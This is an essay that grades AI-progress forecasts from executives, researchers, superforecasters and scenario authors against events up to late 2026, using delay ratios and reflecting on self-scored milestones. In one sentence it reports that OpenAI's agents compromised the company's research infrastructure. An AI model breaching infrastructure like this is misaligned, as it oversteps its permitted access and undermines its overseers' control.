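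The later signs have mostly not appeared. Constantin (2026), in *'We now have an AI research intern'*, reports that Tejal Patwardhan, a research lead at OpenAI, said in late September that the company's models completed more than a third of day-long research tasks with no human help. On Greenblatt's schedule, AI should by then have been completing most engineering tasks that take many months. Research tasks are harder to check than engineering tasks, and another company's models may do better, but these differences seem unlikely to explain a gap between one day and many months. There is also no clear sign that AI now does nearly all research engineering, which the schedule predicted for this month.

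Even so, parts of Amodei's description have come true. He wrote that powerful AI could prove unsolved mathematical theorems, and Patwardhan said OpenAI's models had helped solve more than 100 problems that had been open for decades.

### Where events outran Greenblatt

Progress on the compiler row came early. A compiler turns the code that people write into instructions a computer can run, and by the spring of 2026 Claude had written one for the C language almost entirely on its own. C is much simpler than Rust, so this doesn't quite meet the row's description, but it came more than six months earlier than forecast, and Greenblatt had given that forecast a 6% chance.

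Greenblatt acknowledged the mistake that April in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* ("SWE" means software engineering). He had expected AI's time horizon to be about four times longer on software that is cheap and easy to check than on METR's tasks. He now thought it was about 20 times longer, which put it between a month and several years of human work. On such software, the AI can write its own tests, run them and keep fixing whatever fails, so a bad decision rarely ruins the project. In Greenblatt's trials, AI did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on large software projects after he spent an hour or two writing instructions.

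AI did much worse where good judgement mattered. Greenblatt also asked it to improve something in AI research that people had already optimised well, and it made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress. It was poor at finding ideas and at choosing which ones to spend time on. He thought this kind of judgement was improving considerably more slowly than AI's general ability to do tasks.

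He still roughly doubled his probability that AI would fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028, from about 15% to a little under 30%. In January, Kokotajlo's group had moved its dates later, but it then moved them earlier again. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" went from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group defines this as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Checking this doesn't require a benchmark, but only the company would know whether it had reached that point.

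METR's test no longer has enough hard tasks. In Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI*, Greenblatt writes that the best models do so well on it that their measured time horizons at a 50% success rate are no longer reliable. At 80%, the best public models managed a bit over an hour, when the trend had pointed to three hours by the end of the year. The earlier signs chosen for a forecast about 2028 should therefore come from a test that today's AI mostly fails.

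Anthropic's forecast now looks likely to miss Greenblatt's July deadline, probably by a lot. But Greenblatt, not Anthropic, set the schedule, and a breakthrough could still let AI progress skip several of its steps.

### Ninety per cent of whose code?

Amodei also made a forecast with a much earlier deadline. At the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025, he said AI would be writing 90% of the code "in three to six months", and after a year it "may" be writing practically all of it. The first deadline was September 2025. He gave a percentage and a date but didn't say whose code he meant. He was answering a question about jobs, which suggests he meant the code of programmers in general.

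That autumn Amodei told Marc Benioff, who runs the software company Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and several companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all Anthropic's code, Amodei said it was true on many teams but "not uniformly". Boris Cherny, who heads Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, said the tool wrote "most code" but declined to give a percentage, according to Michigan Public (2025).

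In Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, Greenblatt draws partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees. He looks mainly at merged code, which engineers have accepted into a shared code base, and concludes that AI wrote around 90% of it on a minority of teams but only about 50% across the company. If useful code that is never merged also counts, such as single-use scripts, he thinks the share was probably closer to 90% than to 50%.

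The forecast was less accurate outside Anthropic. Just after the deadline, The Information asked Claude to grade it, and Claude gave it an F. Citing industry surveys, Claude estimated that AI wrote about 40% of all code and 20% to 25% of the code that reached production. A chatbot's summary of surveys is weak evidence, but another survey gave a similar number. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports that 1,149 technology professionals estimated that AI generated or "significantly assisted" an average of 42% of their code in 2025. That figure includes code that AI only helped with, so the share it wrote was presumably lower.

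By now several of the possible readings have come true:

| Whose code | Share near the deadline | When it reached 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Some teams at Anthropic | About 90% | By October 2025, perhaps by the deadline |
| Boris Cherny's | Unknown | By about late November 2025 |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including one-off scripts | Closer to 90% than to 50% | By June 2026, perhaps much earlier |
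| Merged code at Anthropic | About 50% | Probably between May and October 2026 |
| New code at Google | 50% | Not by April 2026, when it was 75% |
| All code everywhere | Perhaps 40% | Unknown; nobody has measured it |

*Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026) is the source of the date for Cherny. It reported in late January that Cherny had written no code himself for more than two months. Anthropic reported a share of "more than 80%" for merged code in May 2026. In October, LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), an article on Anthropic's filing to go public, reported that Claude writes 90% of Claude's code. The date in the table assumes that this figure also describes merged code.

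Even the May figure might reach 90% if the lines were counted slightly differently. Anthropic notes that some of the lines it didn't credit to Claude came from other automatic tools, not people. If Claude wrote 82% of the lines, other tools 9% and people 9%, then Claude wrote 90% of the lines written by either Claude or people. Journalists also mix up these counts. The Decoder put "over 90%" in its headline about Anthropic's June figures and "more than 80 percent" in the article.

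The first half of Amodei's forecast failed on the most natural reading, that AI would write 90% of the code programmers produce. If it referred only to Anthropic's own merged code, a more charitable reading, it probably came true 8 to 13 months after the deadline. Greenblatt had expected Anthropic to reach 90% between December 2025 and June 2026, so he may have been slightly early as well. Nobody can fairly mark the second half of Amodei's forecast wrong, because he said only that AI "may" be writing essentially all code within a year.

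### Why the share of code says little about productivity

Suppose an engineer still writes 100 lines of code a day, and AI adds 900 lines of charts and scripts that she barely needs. AI now writes 90% of her code, but she has gained almost nothing. Greenblatt gives this as a reason to expect small gains even when AI writes a large share of the code, since producing code of little value with AI takes very little effort.

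Even when all the code is useful, the gain is also limited because engineers spend only part of their time writing code. In a hypothetical case, if an engineer spends 40% of her time writing code and AI takes over 90% of that writing, she saves 36% of her time and can work about 1.6 times as fast. If she then spends a tenth of her original time checking the AI's code, the gain falls to about 1.35 times. Anthropic's own figures show a similar gap. In the autumn of 2025, AI was writing about half of the company's merged code, but staff reported speedups of only 20% to 40%.

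By the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer was merging eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, and that human review of code has become a new bottleneck. The share of code written by AI also becomes less informative as it nears 100%. A rise from 90% to 99% looks small, but it would cut the share written by people from 10% to 1%.

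In October 2026, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that the share of code written by AI was no longer relevant and that the company now tracks productivity and quality (Fraga, 2026, *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz*). He may be right about the measure, but outsiders have lost a figure they could compare with earlier ones.

### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025 Sam Altman said he believed OpenAI would have an automated AI research intern by September 2026, according to The Information. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, presented the company's dates as internal goals and said that it "absolutely may be quite wrong about them". A goal differs from a forecast because the company can direct its staff towards the goal, and Greenblatt couldn't tell how much OpenAI was predicting success rather than only aiming for it.

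On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of building a research intern "according to our measurements". It defined a research intern as "a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

This definition is reasonable but lenient. "Can carry out" sets no success rate, so a system that fails most of the time might qualify. "Including" leaves open how many of the tasks must take days, and "under human direction" allows any amount of help. Altman's one-word job title fits this definition, but it also fits what a listener in 2025 might have imagined, which is something closer to a human intern who takes an assignment away and comes back a week later with results.

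OpenAI's report gives an unusual amount of data for a company judging itself. The figures are for mid-August 2026 unless the table lists another period.

| Measure | Figure | Difficulty in interpreting it |
|---|---|---|
| Running time of AI agents | 3.1 eight-hour days for each human workday | An agent's time counts whether or not its work is any good |
| AI use by the median researcher | More than $600 a day at the prices customers pay | Measures what researchers consume, not what they achieve |
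| AI use at the 90th percentile | More than $7,000 a day | The same |
| Experiments per active experimenter | Highest since tracking began in January 2025 | Available computing power also grew |
| Successful tasks of 4 to 8 hours, over six months | More than half needed at least one human intervention | An AI judged success, and OpenAI left out unclear cases |

Before June, agents at OpenAI had run for less total time than people worked, so their running time per human workday more than tripled within about three months. An agent that spends a night on a hopeless approach adds as much to the total running time as one that finds a serious bug. Jungco (2026) observes in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* that 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday may sound like three extra researchers, but it would mean that only if an hour of an agent's time were worth an hour of a researcher's.

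OpenAI states several of these limits. It calls its measurements preliminary and says they don't cover every tool its researchers use. It counts people who manage projects or build infrastructure as researchers. It doesn't expect research as a whole to speed up as much as these numbers imply, because the work that AI can't do will take up more of people's time, and computing power may become scarcer. High-level planning still makes up a minimal share of what the agents write, and people decide which results to pursue.

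Some of the other evidence is less dramatic but harder to inflate. OpenAI's researchers now post fewer requests for technical help in one of the main internal channels for them, and one team has stopped holding office hours for colleagues with broken experiments. People presumably made these changes because the agents were solving their problems, not to improve a reported statistic.

OpenAI probably reached the goal on time by its own definition. It would probably have missed a stricter goal, that AI completes most multi-day research tasks without help. Three weeks later, Patwardhan put the figure for single-day tasks at "more than a third", and she would presumably have said so if it had been above half.

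### When a company marks its own work

OpenAI set the goal, chose the definition, collected the data and announced the result. It had good reasons to announce success, since it was preparing to go public and Altman had publicly given the date. Suppose, using invented numbers, that OpenAI would announce success 95% of the time if an outside panel would agree and 60% of the time if the panel would not. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.6, so the announcement alone should raise a reader's confidence that the panel would agree from 50% to only about 61%.

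The supporting figures deserve more weight than the announcement, especially the unflattering ones. A company that only wanted good publicity could have left out how often its agents need help. OpenAI also disclosed that in July it had shut down a service used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Kersting might reply that dangerous agents sound impressive, but agents that need help with an afternoon's work sound less so. Fortune (2026) called the report "unusually granular" and noted that OpenAI published it without a named author. No individual researcher therefore staked their reputation on the numbers, although Altman and Patwardhan both promoted the milestone on stage.

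Before the deadline, Noam Brown, a senior OpenAI researcher, told The Information that he would choose the company's GPT-5.6 model over a human research intern for most tasks. His remark is weak evidence because he works for OpenAI, but it could be the basis for a better test. OpenAI could give the same 100 tasks to human interns and to its AI, and outside researchers could grade the results without knowing which were the AI's.

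Individual forecasters are also lenient with themselves. Amodei told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that AI had progressed about as he expected, with "plus or minus a year or two here and there". That margin is large for his best-known forecasts, which look only two or three years ahead. If a two-year forecast can be off by two years either way, it counts as correct if the event happens at any time from today until four years from now.

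Companies will often have to supply the evidence about what happens inside them, but they can define their terms before seeing the results. OpenAI could still publish a test and name an outside judge for its next goal, an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI says the law should require AI companies to track this kind of progress publicly, and such a law would be more useful if it also set the definitions in advance.

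## How past forecasts turned out

Besides chief executives, thousands of AI researchers, superforecasters and members of the public have made forecasts about AI progress with specific numbers and dates since 2016. Enough of those dates have now passed to compare the groups' records.

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with actual AI progress over the 18 months to October 2026. Almost everyone expected slower progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. The leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, though Todd thinks only slightly. What they said would happen in six months took six to 18 months.

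A listener who dismissed the executives as salesmen and trusted the superforecasters would therefore have done badly. But the finding about executives is less certain than the others. Panellists answer fixed questions by a deadline, while executives make remarks in interviews, and whoever scores those remarks has to decide which ones count and what they meant.

Todd also scored his own forecasts. In August 2025 he joined LEAP, the expert panel that Tetlock helps to run. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Most of the panel expected less, but AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also predicted 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, by the end of 2026, and AI reached 53% by the end of 2025. Most forecasters expected AI's time horizon at an 80% success rate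 to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April.

He gives two reasons for his errors. AI began improving faster in 2024, and early in 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread the shape of the curve. A test score that rises from 2% to 4% has doubled, so the comparable rise from 10% is to 20%, but he had been thinking of it as a rise to 12%.

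### Experts and superforecasters on the same questions

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which began in 2022, allows a more direct comparison. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 169 experts and superforecasters took part, and events have so far settled 38 of the 172 questions. Four of those 38 were about how AI would score on tests. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

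| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| AI's score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts gave each of these four outcomes two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. The same improvement in language models led to all four, so together they are probably only slightly stronger evidence than one alone, and favour the experts by perhaps 3 to 1. Multiplying the four ratios would give about 65 to 1, but that would be valid only if the outcomes were independent.

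Even that may reflect optimism more than foresight, since people who expect their own field to advance quickly will seem accurate when it does. The experts were also more optimistic than the superforecasters about green technology, which the tournament covered too. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. The experts expected machines to be removing 600,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air, and the superforecasters expected 320,000, but the true figure was 10,000. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

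Members of the public did much worse than the experts and superforecasters, and would have placed around the third percentile of the tournament. But individual experts and superforecasters failed to beat two very simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. Many of the questions suited such rules because they concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, but it still didn't clearly beat the rule that continued the trend. A panel's median is usually a better choice than the forecast of its most famous member.

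### Nearly thirty years out

AI researchers made one of their worst forecasting errors about mathematics. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which Alexander cites on the risk of extinction, is a December 2024 survey of researchers who had published at leading conferences. Todd reports that their median date for AI to solve a famous unsolved problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of these seven problems in 2000. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

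In August and September 2025, LEAP asked its panel for the probability that AI would solve a Millennium problem or substantially help to solve one, which is an easier version of the question. *Wave 2* (2025) covers 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027 and 20% by 2030, and the other two groups gave similar answers. Murphy and colleagues report that the experts' figure for 2040 was 60%, so the experts seem to have thought it would become more likely than not in the later 2030s.

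The panel was therefore wrong by about ten years, compared with nearly thirty for the surveyed researchers. Part of the difference comes from the wording, since LEAP's question required only help from AI. The panel also answered a month or two after AI reached the gold-medal standard at the Olympiad. Todd, who also knew about that result, gave AI only a 7% chance by December 2027.

Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people who predicted this, in July 2025. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry, called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy". Schmidt invests in AI companies, so anyone who rejected the forecast because of his financial interests would have rejected a correct one. His success doesn't show that he is a good forecaster, because many people with money in AI were predicting dramatic advances that summer and some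 were bound to be right.

Researchers haven't always underestimated the pace of AI progress this much. The 2016 survey asked them to date 32 specific milestones, and when Alexander compared their answers with events about six years later, his first impression was that they had got it "just right". They seem to have underestimated later progress more because it accelerated than because they are habitually pessimistic.

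### Forecasters who expected AGI soon

Most respondents to another survey already believed in rapid progress. At the start of 2025, AI Digest, a website and newsletter about AI, asked its readers what would happen by the end of that year, and 421 people responded. Epoch AI describes them as fairly junior: 73% said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, but most of those had five years or less. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

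| Measure | At the start | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems (1 is a human expert's score) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, real software problems | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
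| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

On FrontierMath, these readers did better than LEAP's more distinguished panel. They forecast a score of 40% by the end of 2025 and were almost exactly right. Months later, most LEAP members still expected less than 32% by the end of 2026. Experience and academic standing evidently mattered less than taking the recent trend seriously.

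Even these enthusiasts predicted only half the revenue the companies went on to earn. The survey gave them an out-of-date starting figure, but that explains only part of the error. The three companies' true revenue at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Tripling it, which was at the high end of the growth respondents assumed, would have given $19.2 billion, but revenue grew 4.8 times.

Investors who paid a seemingly absurd price for OpenAI came closer to predicting its growth. To justify its early-2025 valuation by the standards of ordinary software companies, OpenAI had to nearly quadruple its revenue, which rose from about $5.5 billion to about $20 billion within the year.

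### How *AI 2027* is doing

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) makes many dated predictions, so readers can compare the pace of real events with the pace of its scenario. Kokotajlo and his colleagues considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were later, so it is a little unfair to grade the scenario as their central forecast.

In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the quantities they had predicted were progressing at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised the estimate to about 75% in July. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at 70% to 90%. At that pace, what takes ten months in the scenario takes 11 to 14 months in reality.

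Some of the scenario's individual predictions were far off. It predicted that AI would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025, but the best real score by then was 74.5%, and AI still hadn't reached 85% by the end of the year. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion instead of $18 billion.

The overall score depends on how the predictions are averaged. The group averaged within categories of prediction before combining them, which was less flattering than counting every prediction separately. Separate counting would have given an average pace of 75% and a median of 84%. The time-horizon forecast is harder to score. METR's figures were growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical path from the group's 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the group's published graph, because the graph contained an error. It seems fair to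 hold forecasters to the graph that their readers saw.

By November the scenario's central idea, that AI would speed up AI research, was holding up better than many of its details. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that if this is right, reality is five months ahead of the scenario on that measure. In February it had been behind. The lead is very uncertain, because METR wouldn't be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.

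The forecasters have changed their dates accordingly. Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moved from mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's April update to November 2027 by August. The November update says that AI able to replace a company's whole research staff will probably arrive during 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows things down, a view all its authors share. In August Kokotajlo, the most optimistic of them, had thought there was only an even chance of that happening before 2029. They are clearly responding to evidence, but anyone who made plans around one of their medians this year would have had to change them within months.

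### Measuring how late a forecast was

Todd's "six to 18" months and the pace of *AI 2027* both express a delay ratio, which is the time an event took divided by the time forecast, with both counted from the day of the forecast. A ratio of 1 means the event was on time, 2 means it took twice as long as forecast, and below 1 means it came early. Todd's rule for company leaders is a ratio between 1 and 3. A pace of 70% to 90% is a ratio between 1.1 and 1.4.

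In 1958, the computer scientists Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue won in 1997 (The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions, 2026), so it took 39 years, 3.9 times as long as they predicted.

| Forecast | Time forecast | Time taken | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024: AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | About 29 years | 21 months | 0.06 |
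| Todd, August 2025: AI scores 32% on FrontierMath | 16 months | 4 months at most | 0.25 at most |
| OpenAI, October 2025: a research intern, on its own definition | 11 months | 11 months | 1 |
| Musk, April 2024: AI smarter than any one person | 20 months | 32 months so far | At least 1.6 |
| Hinton, 2016: no more need to train radiologists | 5 years | 10 years so far | At least 2 |
| Amodei, March 2025: AI writes 90% of code, counting only Anthropic's merged code | 6 months | 14 to 19 months | 2.3 to 3.2 |
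| *AI 2027*, April 2025: an AI company worth $500 billion | 2 months | 6 months | 3 |
| Musk, April 2019: a million Tesla robotaxis | 20 months | More than 74 months | More than 3.7 |
| Simon and Newell, 1958: a computer is chess champion | 10 years | 39 years | 3.9 |

The same delay raises the ratio more for a short forecast than for a long one. OpenAI reached its $500 billion valuation only four months later than in the scenario, which gives a ratio of 3. A development forecast to take 20 years that actually takes 30 is a decade late, but its ratio is 1.5.

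Forecasts that haven't come true yet should still be counted, even though they have no final ratio. Musk's forecast of April 2024 gave AI 20 months. By December 2026, 32 months had passed, so the ratio is at least 32 divided by 20, or 1.6, and it will keep rising until the event happens. Suppose a founder has made five forecasts. Three came true, with ratios of 0.9, 1.2 and 1.5, and the other two have already reached 2 and 3. Her median is 1.2 if you count only the three that came true, but 1.5 if you count all five, and it will stay at 1.5 however long the last two take. Nobody can calculate her average yet, which is a good reason to use medians here.

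Long-range forecasts cause the opposite problem. A forecast made in 2024 for 2054 can have a final ratio by 2026 only if the event happened far earlier than predicted. The same researchers gave dates for many other events, and those that happen on time or late can't appear in a table like this for years. So the 0.06 is a bad miss about mathematics, but it would be wrong to average it with other settled cases and conclude that researchers always predict dates that are too late. Questions with a fixed date are safer because they can be scored on that date whatever happens. FrontierMath was a question of this kind, and most LEAP members' forecasts for it were too low, so Todd's finding about experts doesn't depend only on events that happened early.

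### Musk's dates and Hinton's radiologists

In April 2024, Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than any one person by the end of 2025, and critics offered to bet large sums against him. He evidently accepts that he was wrong, since he said at Davos in January 2026 that it would happen by the end of that year, or 2027 at the latest. Over those 21 months, his predicted date slipped by 12 to 24 months. If a forecaster's date slips about as fast as time passes, listeners learn that he thinks the event is close but not much about when it will happen.

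Musk has done the same with cars for longer. In October 2016 he said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. It didn't, and in April 2019 he told Tesla's investors that there would be more than a million of its robotaxis on the road the following year. When the company finally began a robotaxi service, in Austin in June 2025, it had a small number of cars with an employee sitting in each. Musk was forecasting his own company's product, with access to all its test results and considerable control over its engineers, but he also had an interest in its share price. Despite his inside knowledge, his error was larger than any Todd attributes to the heads of AI companies.

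Financial interest doesn't explain Geoffrey Hinton's mistaken forecast about radiologists. Hinton, whose work on neural networks later won him a Nobel Prize, said in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now" because deep learning would obviously do better than them within five years. He divided his time between the University of Toronto and Google, but he had no company to raise money for and little to gain from a shortage of radiologists. The number of radiologists in the United States rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), and there still weren't enough of them in 2025. Bolt (2026) reports in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* that Hinton has admitted his mistake about jobs. Bolt was writing for Townhall, a conservative opinion site, and used the admission to criticize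 AI "doomerism".

But the headcount tests only part of what Hinton said. He predicted that machines would read scans better than doctors, and based a conclusion about training on that. AI Forecast Ledger scores him on whether demand for radiologists fell, which tests the conclusion. Even if a program read scans better than doctors, they could still have more work than they can handle, because they do other things all day and because people order more scans when scans are cheaper. Hinton knew the technology as well as anyone, but he was forecasting a profession he had never practised. Fortune judged Amodei largely accurate about capabilities and less so about their effects, which is a similar weakness.

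### Which forecasts people remember

In September 2026, the site AI Forecast Ledger listed 11 AI forecasts, of which five had come due and one had come true. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, had bet that an AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The site collects what it calls the "loudest" predictions, and people don't usually get loud about forecasts that things will go roughly as expected. Its hit rate of one in five therefore applies to bold public claims, not to what AI executives say in general.

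The site also gives no credit to forecasts that come true slightly late. It lists Amodei's forecast about 90% of code as a miss, which is correct on the most natural reading. Someone who scored by delay ratio and counted only Anthropic's code would put it near the late end of Todd's range. The two scorers could form opposite impressions of Amodei from the same facts. The site also marks Altman wrong for saying that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, although he wrote that "we may see" the first ones do so.

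The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions goes further and lists only forecasts that failed or are still open. It includes a 1970 forecast by Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT, that a machine would have the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years. The archive can't show how often such people are right, because it leaves out forecasts that came true. There is also no comparable collection of things that experts wrongly said AI wouldn't do for decades. A founder's broken promise is more memorable than a survey median of 2054 because it comes with a quotation from a known person.

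Scorers who lean the other way also have a stake in their findings. In March 2025 Todd published an article arguing for a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of falling for the executives' hype. His review, which found that the hype was nearly right, therefore also defends him against that charge. Epoch AI wrote its review with AI Digest and Kokotajlo's group, and the survey was partly designed to track that group's view of the future. Kokotajlo's group also graded its own scenario.

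None of these people hid their misses. Todd calls his estimate for the Millennium problems "woefully off", and Lifland and Kokotajlo published a spreadsheet of their quantitative predictions that anyone can re-score. In *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly collection of forecasts, Jessica Taylor marks as false her own 2023 guess about which word puzzles language models would fail to solve, because she had underestimated the models. Readers can check all of this much more easily than they can check whether a scorer chose the right remarks by chief executives.

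### Test scores, revenue and jobs

The ranking of the groups could depend on the subject. An earlier study, published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, examined a Metaculus forecasting tournament with cash prizes. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks, as they did later, but overestimated the growth of computing power, the number of publications and, to a lesser extent, economic measures.

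Since then, forecasters have also underestimated AI revenue. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but Todd notes that the companies had passed $100 billion by July. *AI 2027*, which most people thought wildly aggressive, predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026. Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Forecasters slightly underestimated how much people would use AI at work, too. Most expected it to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7%.

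Most forecasters, including Todd, expected AI to have no large effect on output or employment by now, and it hasn't had one. A superforecaster who greatly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics in 2026 may have been right about jobs in the same year, and someone deciding whether to retrain cares much more about jobs. Patel, the interviewer, says that models become impressive as fast as the optimists expect, but become useful only as fast as the sceptics expect. Epoch AI thinks its survey largely supports this, except on revenue, since customers are paying for AI even though economists can't yet find its effect in the national figures.

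### From one year to ten

There is little good evidence that people who were right about 2025 can also be trusted about 2035. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between how accurate people were on the short-range questions and how much risk they saw over the century ahead.

The AI Digest survey supports the same conclusion. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted higher test scores for 2025 than those who expected them later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. People can also agree about next year's scores while disagreeing by decades about when AGI will arrive. Ege Erdil, who estimated in early 2025 that AGI was 30 years away, doubts that benchmarks measure progress towards it very well, so another year of high scores would do little to change his forecast, and it isn't obvious that it should.

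Todd's rule for company leaders has the same limit, because it comes from promises about the next few months. Applied to the "year or two" in Amodei's June 2026 forecast, it would give a range of mid-2027 to mid-2032. Nobody has checked whether the rule holds over periods that long, and Musk's record on robotaxis suggests it sometimes doesn't.

It is also unclear why the surveyed researchers' median forecast for human-level AI fell from 45 years away in 2016 to 24 in 2023. Sarma and colleagues ask whether the researchers were learning from the evidence or falling into the old habit of predicting AGI in 15 to 25 years, and the 24-year forecast is consistent with both explanations.

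The experts and superforecasters will get a longer-range test in 2030, when more tournament questions come due. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The experts gave that a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. If he does, the likelihood ratio will favour the experts by nine to one. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, too little to restore much of the reputation they lost on mathematics.

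## Forecasts that cost the speaker something

Nobody can score most forecasts about the 2030s yet, but a reader can ask what the speaker would lose if they were wrong. That loss is informative only if the speaker's net loss would be larger when the claim is false than when it is true. In May 2026 Anthropic's policy institute asked how to run a "fire drill" for an intelligence explosion, in which AI would suddenly start improving very fast. This is weak evidence that Anthropic expects an explosion soon, though Axios remarked that laboratories don't plan fire drills for problems they think are decades away. A tabletop exercise costs the same small sum whenever the explosion comes, so a company with no idea of the date could easily afford one.

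Suppose a founder would gain $10 million if customers believed that her AI could do their accounts within two years, and she promises to pay them $30 million if it can't. If she thinks the chance of success is p, she expects to make 10 − 30(1 − p) million dollars, which is positive only if p is above two-thirds. Customers who know these figures can infer that she is more than two-thirds confident. Now suppose that her company would pay the $30 million, and that she owns a tenth of the company. Her own expected loss falls to 3(1 − p) million dollars, so she comes out ahead even if she is certain the AI will fail, and customers can no longer infer anything about her confidence from the same promise.

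Even when the founder's own money is at stake, her promise shows only what she believes, since a sincere optimist would make it happily. Such financial risk discourages deliberate exaggeration, but it doesn't correct for wishful thinking or the tendency of optimists to become founders.

### What securities law makes expensive

In the United States, the legal risk of a forecast depends heavily on where the speaker makes it. A company that sells shares to the public must file a registration statement, which includes the prospectus that investors read. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if this document misstated an important fact or misled them by leaving one out. They don't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can defend themselves by showing that they investigated with reasonable care, which gives them a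 reason to cut a chief executive's rash claims.

The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 made forecasting much safer for companies whose shares already trade. Its "safe harbour" protects forward-looking statements from private lawsuits if the company attached meaningful warnings or if the investors can't prove that the speaker actually knew the forecast was false. The safe harbour excludes initial public offerings and companies that don't yet file regular reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

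| Where an executive makes the forecast | What investors who sue mainly have to show |
|---|---|
| Interview, while the company is private | The executive knew it was misleading or was reckless about it, and they relied on it and lost money |
| Prospectus for an initial public offering | An important statement was untrue or misleading |
| Results call, after the company is listed | The warnings were inadequate and the executive actually knew the forecast was false |

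Anthropic has moved through all three rows. A forecast that would have been legally risky in its prospectus in October 2026 carries less legal risk now that its shares trade, so that risk is a slightly weaker reason to believe its future forecasts to investors.

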